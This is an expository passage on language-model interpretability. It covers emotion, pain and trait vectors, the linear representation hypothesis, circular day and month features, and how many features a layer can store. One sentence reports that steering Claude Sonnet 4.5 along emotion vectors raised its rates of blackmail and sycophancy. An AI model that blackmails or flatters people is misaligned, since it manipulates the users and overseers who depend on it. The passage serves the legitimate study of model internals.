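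A vector may also go out of date when its model is trained further. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, fitted vectors to separate maths problems from factual questions in a small language model, Qwen3 0.6B, before and after such training. The old and new vectors each worked almost perfectly, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.45. Word frequencies alone separated the two kinds of question nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.99 compared with 1.00 for the vectors. Nabi studied types of task rather than character traits, but anyone monitoring a trait should check that its vector still works after the model changes.

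### Emotions and pain

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) looked for emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. It had to convey each emotion through events, actions and sensations, without using the emotion's name or direct synonyms.

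To compute the vector for "fear", for example, the researchers subtracted the mean activations for stories about other emotions from the mean activations for stories about fear. They then removed the main directions along which activations varied in neutral dialogues, since these have little to do with emotion.

Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the two main axes roughly matched how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model also represents the speaker's emotions separately from those of the other person in a conversation. Steering along emotion vectors changed the model's preferences and its rates of misbehavior, including blackmail and sycophancy.

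Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and don't imply that the model feels anything. They say the "fear" vector represents the concept of fear, which the model needs in order to write about a frightened character or respond to a frightened user. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training a model to act like a character may lead it to imitate parts of human psychology. The concept of fear can then affect what the assistant does, much as fear would affect a character in a story. *Functional Emotion Without Character* treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. The Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether the findings can teach us anything about emotions in the brain.

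A vector may still represent only vocabulary even when the emotion words are banned. A story about desperation may mention an arrest, a lost job and a failed marriage, and these words often appear near "desperate" in other texts. Barenholtz ran a similar test on 709 stories about 12 emotions, using only averages of static word vectors. Difference-of-means vectors fitted to these averages identified the right emotion for 41–51% of new stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Vectors made only from the names of the emotions were right for 28–33%.

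However, averages of word vectors can't explain the steering results or the tests in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed a quantity in a scenario but kept the wording almost the same. Barenholtz regards these as the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

Pain raises the same problem, and its vector also depends on the examples used to compute it. Tagliabue and colleagues, whose 2026 study Barenholtz reanalysed, fitted a "pain" vector in 25 language models. Steering along it made models express worthlessness and failure. They first subtracted the average for a set of control sentences that included fear and negative emotion. The vector then seemed distinct from fear and other negative emotions, with cosine similarities of 0.12 and 0.21. When they used only neutral sentences as the baseline, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

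Suppose the first of two units represents distress and the second represents pain in particular. Sentences about pain have the activation (1, 1), sentences about fear (1, 0) and neutral sentences (0, 0). Pain minus neutral is (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the fear direction, (1, 0). Pain minus fear is (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0. Each vector correctly describes a different contrast, but someone who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that the model represents pain as unrelated to fear.

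Static word vectors reproduced this dependence on the baseline and separated new pain sentences from the controls with an AUC of 0.85–0.88, compared with 0.91–1.00 for the language models. The language models also clearly separated pain from intense positive experiences, which the word vectors barely did.

### Where the labels come from

These concepts differ most in what could show that a label is wrong.

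| Concepts | What determines the right label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board | The rules of the game | Decoding, sensitivity and intervention |
| Known chess concepts | A computer program | Decoding |
| New chess concepts | No label, only example positions | Learning by other networks and by four people |
| Place and time | Coordinates and dates | Decoding, with a few interventions on single units |
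| Traits, emotions and pain | The researchers' examples | Decoding and steering |

The truth directions in Llama 2 belong near the top of this table, because people can check whether a city is in a given country. Some chess concepts are less objective than they look, since Stockfish's score for threats depends partly on its programmers' judgement of how serious each threat is.

Researchers have no independent record against which to check the label of a trait or emotion vector. If a model's "fear" vector is active, they can check whether the text is about something frightening or whether the model becomes more cautious, but both could also be true of a "danger" vector. Steering can show that the vector affects the model's behavior, but not which label is right. Comparisons with closely related concepts are therefore more important here than for the Othello board, where the state of every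 square is known.

An independent record doesn't guarantee that researchers will look for the right concept, though. Li and colleagues knew the colour of every disc but missed the linear representation because the network's concept was "mine", not "black". Nanda and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped. Both concepts are easy to label once someone has thought of them.

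The new chess concepts are harder to check because they have no names or labels. The directions that sparse autoencoders find also start out without them. People can name a direction from its examples, but the name may leave out whatever was new about it. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether the examples helped someone choose better moves, which doesn't require a name. This test works in chess because a far stronger player can supply the answers, but few other subjects have a comparable expert.

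## Concepts that do not fit a single direction

Concept vectors, probes and steering usually treat a concept as one direction. The general claim behind this is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way.

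A single feature stored in another way refutes the strong form, that all features are directions. A few such exceptions would not refute the looser version, that nearly all features are directions. Counterexamples can't refute the weak form, that some features are directions, because it allows other features to be stored differently.

### Stored, read and changed

"Linear" can also mean different things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three notions, which roughly correspond to these claims:

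- A feature is stored linearly if it contributes a fixed vector, multiplied by the feature's value, to the activation.
- It can be read linearly if the dot product of the activation with some vector gives its value.
- It can be changed linearly if adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the feature in the output and leaves unrelated features alone.

A feature can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In the earlier example of superposition, a layer with two units stores three features linearly, along directions 120° apart. The three directions sum to zero, so their dot products with any probe also sum to zero. A probe that outputs 1 for feature A must therefore have outputs for B and C that sum to −1, although both should be 0. The ReLU corrected this when only one feature was active, but it made the readout nonlinear.

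Suppose a layer stores a number *z* as the activation (*z*, *z*²). A linear probe can read *z* from the first unit. But going from 1 to 2 means adding (1, 3), and going from 2 to 3 means adding (1, 5), so no single vector raises every number by 1. As earlier sections showed, a network also may not use a feature that a probe reads perfectly.

Even a feature that is both stored and read linearly can need one vector for storage and another for reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, since its dot product is 1 with the first vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the second. The overlap between the two storage vectors does no harm because each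 probe only has to be at right angles to the other feature's storage vector.

### What a testable claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues argue that asking whether the hypothesis is true has no definite answer until the researcher specifies a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Their evidence is that changing any of these can change the result:

- The definition mattered in the Othello network, where linear probes could read "mine" and "yours" but not black and white.
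- The dataset mattered for GloVe word vectors, which solved 75% of one set of analogies and under 30% of a larger set.
- The location matters because probes and steering often work best in the middle layers. The main mathematical results, including those of Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer, so they can't justify linear methods elsewhere.

A change of model matters too, as Nabi found when further training turned a direction without making the distinction any harder to read.

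Lee and colleagues propose calling a feature linearly represented if some linear readout keeps the average error on the chosen dataset below a stated tolerance. They treat the claim that the network uses the feature as separate.

This makes each claim testable but very narrow. Many confirmed cases wouldn't establish the strong form or predict whether the next feature will be linear. One study that the survey reviews does offer a partial prediction. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, relations whose members often appear together in training text, such as countries and their capitals, tended to be linear, while rarer pairings, such as companies and their CEOs, did not.

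### Angles depend on the coordinates

Yao and colleagues add the requirement to state which representations count as the same. They regard the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims that differ on this point. If only rotations, reflections and shifts leave a representation the same, then lengths and angles are real properties of it. If rescaling the whole space also leaves it the same, only angles are. If any invertible linear transformation does, neither lengths nor angles are meaningful, but whether points lie on a line and how many dimensions they span still are.

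A language model's last layer scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the activation with that word's output vector. Subtracting the output vector for "king" from the one for "queen" therefore gives a probe for gender, and subtracting an English word's vector from that of its French equivalent gives a probe for language.

Suppose the layer has two units, and the gender and language probes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can replace the second unit with the second minus the first and adjust the output vectors so that the model's outputs stay the same.

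| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| An activation | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Gender probe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Language probe | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gender and language readings | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Cosine similarity of the probes | 0 | 0.71 |
| Vector that changes only gender | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Vector that changes only language | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of these vectors | 0 | −0.71 |

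After this transformation, the model still gives every word the same score, but two concepts that looked unrelated now look similar if we compare their probes and opposed if we compare the vectors that change them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any other invertible transformation would also leave the scores unchanged, as with the word embeddings described earlier.

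The same freedom exists inside the attention layers, which compare tokens through dot products of two sets of vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues note that in ordinary dot-product attention, any invertible linear transformation of the queries can be offset by a matching change to the keys. A cosine similarity measured there therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, even though the model could compute the same function with many other choices.

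Some properties do not depend on the coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a theorem that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold in either all or none of the models with the same output probabilities.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues respond by choosing a way to measure angles that fits the concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king" can become "queen" or the French "roi", and both changes together give "reine". The causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which the probes for separable concepts are at right angles. It has the form

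⟨*x*, *y*⟩ = *x*ᵀ*My*

where *M* is a matrix. Park and colleagues estimate *M* as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors for the whole vocabulary.

In the new coordinates, a suitable *M* has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The inner product of the gender probe (1, 0) with the language probe (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the ordinary dot product in the original coordinates. Multiplying a probe by *M* also gives a vector for steering. For the gender probe, this vector is (1, −1), and adding it raises the gender reading by 1 without changing the language reading. Adding the probe itself would raise both readings by 1.

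The causal inner product unites the three notions of "linear", at least at the last layer. In experiments on Llama 2, concepts such as gender, translation and plurals were linear in this sense, and the directions for separable concepts were nearly at right angles.

The method works only for two-sided concepts with matching pairs of single tokens, such as "male" and "female", according to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). Lee and colleagues also cite findings that weaken the evidence from right angles. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and rescaling by the covariance can bring them closer to right angles, whether or not the concepts are separable. A researcher should therefore expect right angles even from a poor choice of *M*.

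### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known counterexamples to the strong form: language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1.

| Day | Position | Step to the next day |
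|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0, −0.87) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

The average position of the seven days is (0, 0). The seven steps from each day to the next also add up to zero, because they return to the starting day. A difference of means for "one day later" would therefore be zero. No direction can order the days so that each projects further than the day before, because the projections of the steps add up to zero and so can't all be positive. Along (1, 0), for example, Tuesday ties with Sunday and Wednesday with Saturday.

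A rotation of 51.4° moves each day to the next, which is a linear operation on the plane but not the addition of a vector. Each day still has its own direction. The projection onto Wednesday's position is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for its neighbours and less for the other days, so a linear classifier can detect Wednesday. The circle is therefore compatible with the weak form of the hypothesis, and Engels and colleagues agree that it is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane.

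A plane could also just combine two unrelated features, so the team defined what makes a feature irreducible. No rotation of the axes can split an irreducible feature into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude. It also cannot be split into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. In practice, the team measured how close a feature came to either kind of split.

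Researchers looked for features that do not fit a single direction by grouping sparse autoencoder entries that pointed in similar directions. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility. Few other high-ranking groups were interpretable, and the researchers didn't know whether this was because such features are rare or because the method misses them.

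### Whether models use the circle

Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Of 144 questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

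For Mistral and Llama, the team intervened in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's name to positions on a circle.
2. They moved the activation to the position of a different day.
3. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, so that the model couldn't get the original day from there.

In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When the team tried positions throughout the plane in one layer of Mistral, the answer depended mostly on the angle. This is strong evidence that the models get the day from its position on the circle.

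Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not calculate by rotating the circle on which it represents the months.

They showed this by patching a small subspace of the activations between prompts. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to produce 14. When the model answered a months question wrongly, the patch still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. The calculation takes place around layer 18, but the team could find a circle for the answer only in layers 22 to 25.

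The sums also lie on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers better than a 12-month year. So the model represents the question and the answer on the circle of months, but uses different circles to get from one to the other. A vector or plane can be causally important where a model reads an input, without showing how the model calculates the answer.

### Whether the space between days means anything

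If a concept lies on a curve, steering along a straight line leaves the curve. In the example, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and not near any day. The midpoint of the arc is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving along a curve with moving along a straight line between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. When they moved along the straight line, the answer jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. They found similar results for months, letters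 and ages.

They also compared distances between activations with differences between the model's output probabilities. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve but only 0.36 for straight-line distances. For days, it was 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 in a straight line.

A smooth curve through the points for the seven days doesn't show that the positions between them represent anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the positions between days represent anything and found little support for the idea.

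In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time shifted a day's position on the circle of days by at most 6.3°, although neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the day halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step off the circle, based on the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day was thus much closer to an ordinary direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the days.

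In sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. These sentences therefore didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either.

Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes partly because they intervened late, at layer 28 of 32, where the activation affects the output fairly directly. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They conclude that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days favour that conclusion because there are only seven, and the team left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

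### Categories as shapes with corners

Many categories have several members with no order among them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the causal inner product to such categories. It represents a feature such as "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length, instead of only a direction. A category is then the shape whose corners are its members' vectors.

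For a simple category, this shape is a simplex, which has the fewest corners possible for its number of dimensions. Three members form a triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and in general a category with *k* members needs *k* − 1 dimensions. The theory also predicts right angles between levels of a hierarchy. For example, the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals should be perpendicular to the direction that represents animals in general. The team reported support for these predictions in the language model Gemma, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

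*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, argues that the same right angles and shapes appear practically everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict them. Three vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another are all √2 apart, so their ends form an equilateral triangle. The vectors for unrelated words such as "spoon", "Tuesday" and "tax" could therefore form a triangle almost as close to equilateral as the one for three kinds of animal.

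Another possible reason for the simplices is that the network was trained to choose between options. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) explains that ordinary classifiers also tend to place their classes at the corners of a simplex in the final layer, and that other researchers have extended this result to language models by treating each next word as a class. The circle of days is better evidence of meaning, because neighbouring days are closer together and random vectors wouldn't be in the right order.

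### Regions instead of directions

A concept can be represented by a region of activation space instead of a direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022 for concepts whose examples lie in several separate clusters. Their method uses a classifier that compares each new activation with the examples instead of drawing a flat boundary.

In the two-unit Othello example, no linear classifier can separate black discs, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from white ones, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A classifier can get all four cases right by adding up an activation's similarity to the examples of each class and choosing the class with the larger total, where the similarity of two activations is exp(−*d*²) and *d* is the distance between them. At (1, 1), the total is about 1 for black and about 0.04 for white.

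But this classifier could learn any other labelling of the four points just as well, so its success is weak evidence about the network. It would also have hidden the simpler "mine" and "yours" coding. And a region has no single vector that we could add to an activation or measure a derivative along.

### Subspaces instead of directions

A subspace keeps more of the simplicity of a direction. Engels and colleagues suggest revising the idea of superposition so that an activation is a sum of many small features, each with its own few dimensions:

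*a* = Σ *V*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as the coordinates of a point on a circle, and the columns of *V*ᵢ span the feature's subspace. If each *V*ᵢ has only one column, this is the ordinary version with one direction per feature. Patching works much as before, except that it replaces several projections at once.

Using a subspace requires choosing its number of dimensions. Feucht and colleagues tried up to 8 for days and months and up to 16 for hours and addition, and the largest number usually worked best. A subspace also has no built-in "more" or "less" of a concept, and its axes can be rotated freely, so a researcher who finds one still has to work out what its shape means. Searching over more directions also increases the chances that a method trained to affect the output will find a hidden pathway.

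### Fillers and roles

Adding concept vectors also loses their order. If the activation for a sentence were the sum of its words' vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same activation. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that networks combine a vector for each filler, such as "dog", with a vector for its role, such as "subject".

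The combination is a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "man" (0, 1), and let "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, the two sentences become:

| Sentence | Sum of the words | Sum of the filler-role products |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Man bites dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

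In the full proposal, a linear map turns this list into an activation. Every pairing, such as "dog as subject", still has its own fixed vector, so the linear representation hypothesis could also describe these vectors. The proposal adds that "dog as subject" and "dog as object" share a part. With 77 occupations in two roles, there are 154 pairings but only 79 vectors to learn, one for each occupation and each role.

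Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 90% of the variance in three models that produce sentence embeddings, and over 60% in three language models. They also used it to predict how an activation would differ if the sentence had a different subject. Patching with the predicted difference had almost the same effect as patching with real activations (correlation above 0.999 across layers and positions).

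In some small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers, linear probes couldn't reliably decode every position, but activations rebuilt from fillers and roles almost always produced the right output.

However, the researchers supplied the fillers and roles, and every sentence had the same structure. For ordinary text, someone would have to decide what the roles are, including those in nested clauses. Tensor products also grow quickly, since combining a 128-number filler vector with a 4-number role vector gives 512 numbers.

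### How many features a layer can store

A network might still use directions for most features. The number that fit in a layer would then depend on how many units it has. Garg and colleagues calculated how many units *d* a layer needs to store *m* features linearly, so that every feature can be read with an error below ε. They assume that at most *k* features are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1.

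If the readout can be non-linear, classical results show that about *k* log(*m*/*k*) units are enough, up to a constant factor. For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of units proportional to

*k*² log *m*

is enough, and that the layer needs at least a number proportional to

(*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*)

where the constants depend on ε. The required number of units grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it has units. But with linear readouts, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the units needed, whereas with non-linear readouts it roughly doubles them. Adding a constant and an activation function such as the ReLU to each linear readout doesn't help much.

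The proof that *k*² log *m* is enough uses random directions. Suppose no two directions overlap by more than ε/*k*. The *k* active features can then disturb any reading by at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε. Random directions achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ if

*d* = 2(*k*/ε)² (2 ln *m* + ln(1/δ))

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives:

| Features | Active at once | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 26,000 |
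| 1 trillion | 10 | 48,000 |
| 1 million | 20 | 103,000 |

A million times more features needs less than twice as many units, but twice as many active features needs four times as many.

For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that with too few units, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so if those *k* features are active together, their effects add up to an error larger than ε.

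Garg and colleagues construct a case in which linear probes can read every feature even though all the storage vectors point in almost the same direction, so the result doesn't require storage vectors to be nearly perpendicular. But if both the storage vectors and the probes have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, the storage vectors of different features must be nearly at right angles.

These results describe what a layer could do, and trained networks may be quite different. The guarantee covers every possible combination of *k* features, including the worst. For a million features in a layer of 4,096 units, the formula above allows only about four to be active at once. But if the overlaps were random in sign, they would mostly cancel. With 100 active features of strength 1, the typical error would be √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A network that could tolerate occasional mistakes,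 or whose features rarely formed bad combinations, could therefore have far more features active at once.

Nobody knows how many features are typically active in a real model, or whether training finds arrangements as good as random ones. A real network doesn't need to read every feature at every layer. The calculation also assumes linear storage, so it can't show that networks store features that way.
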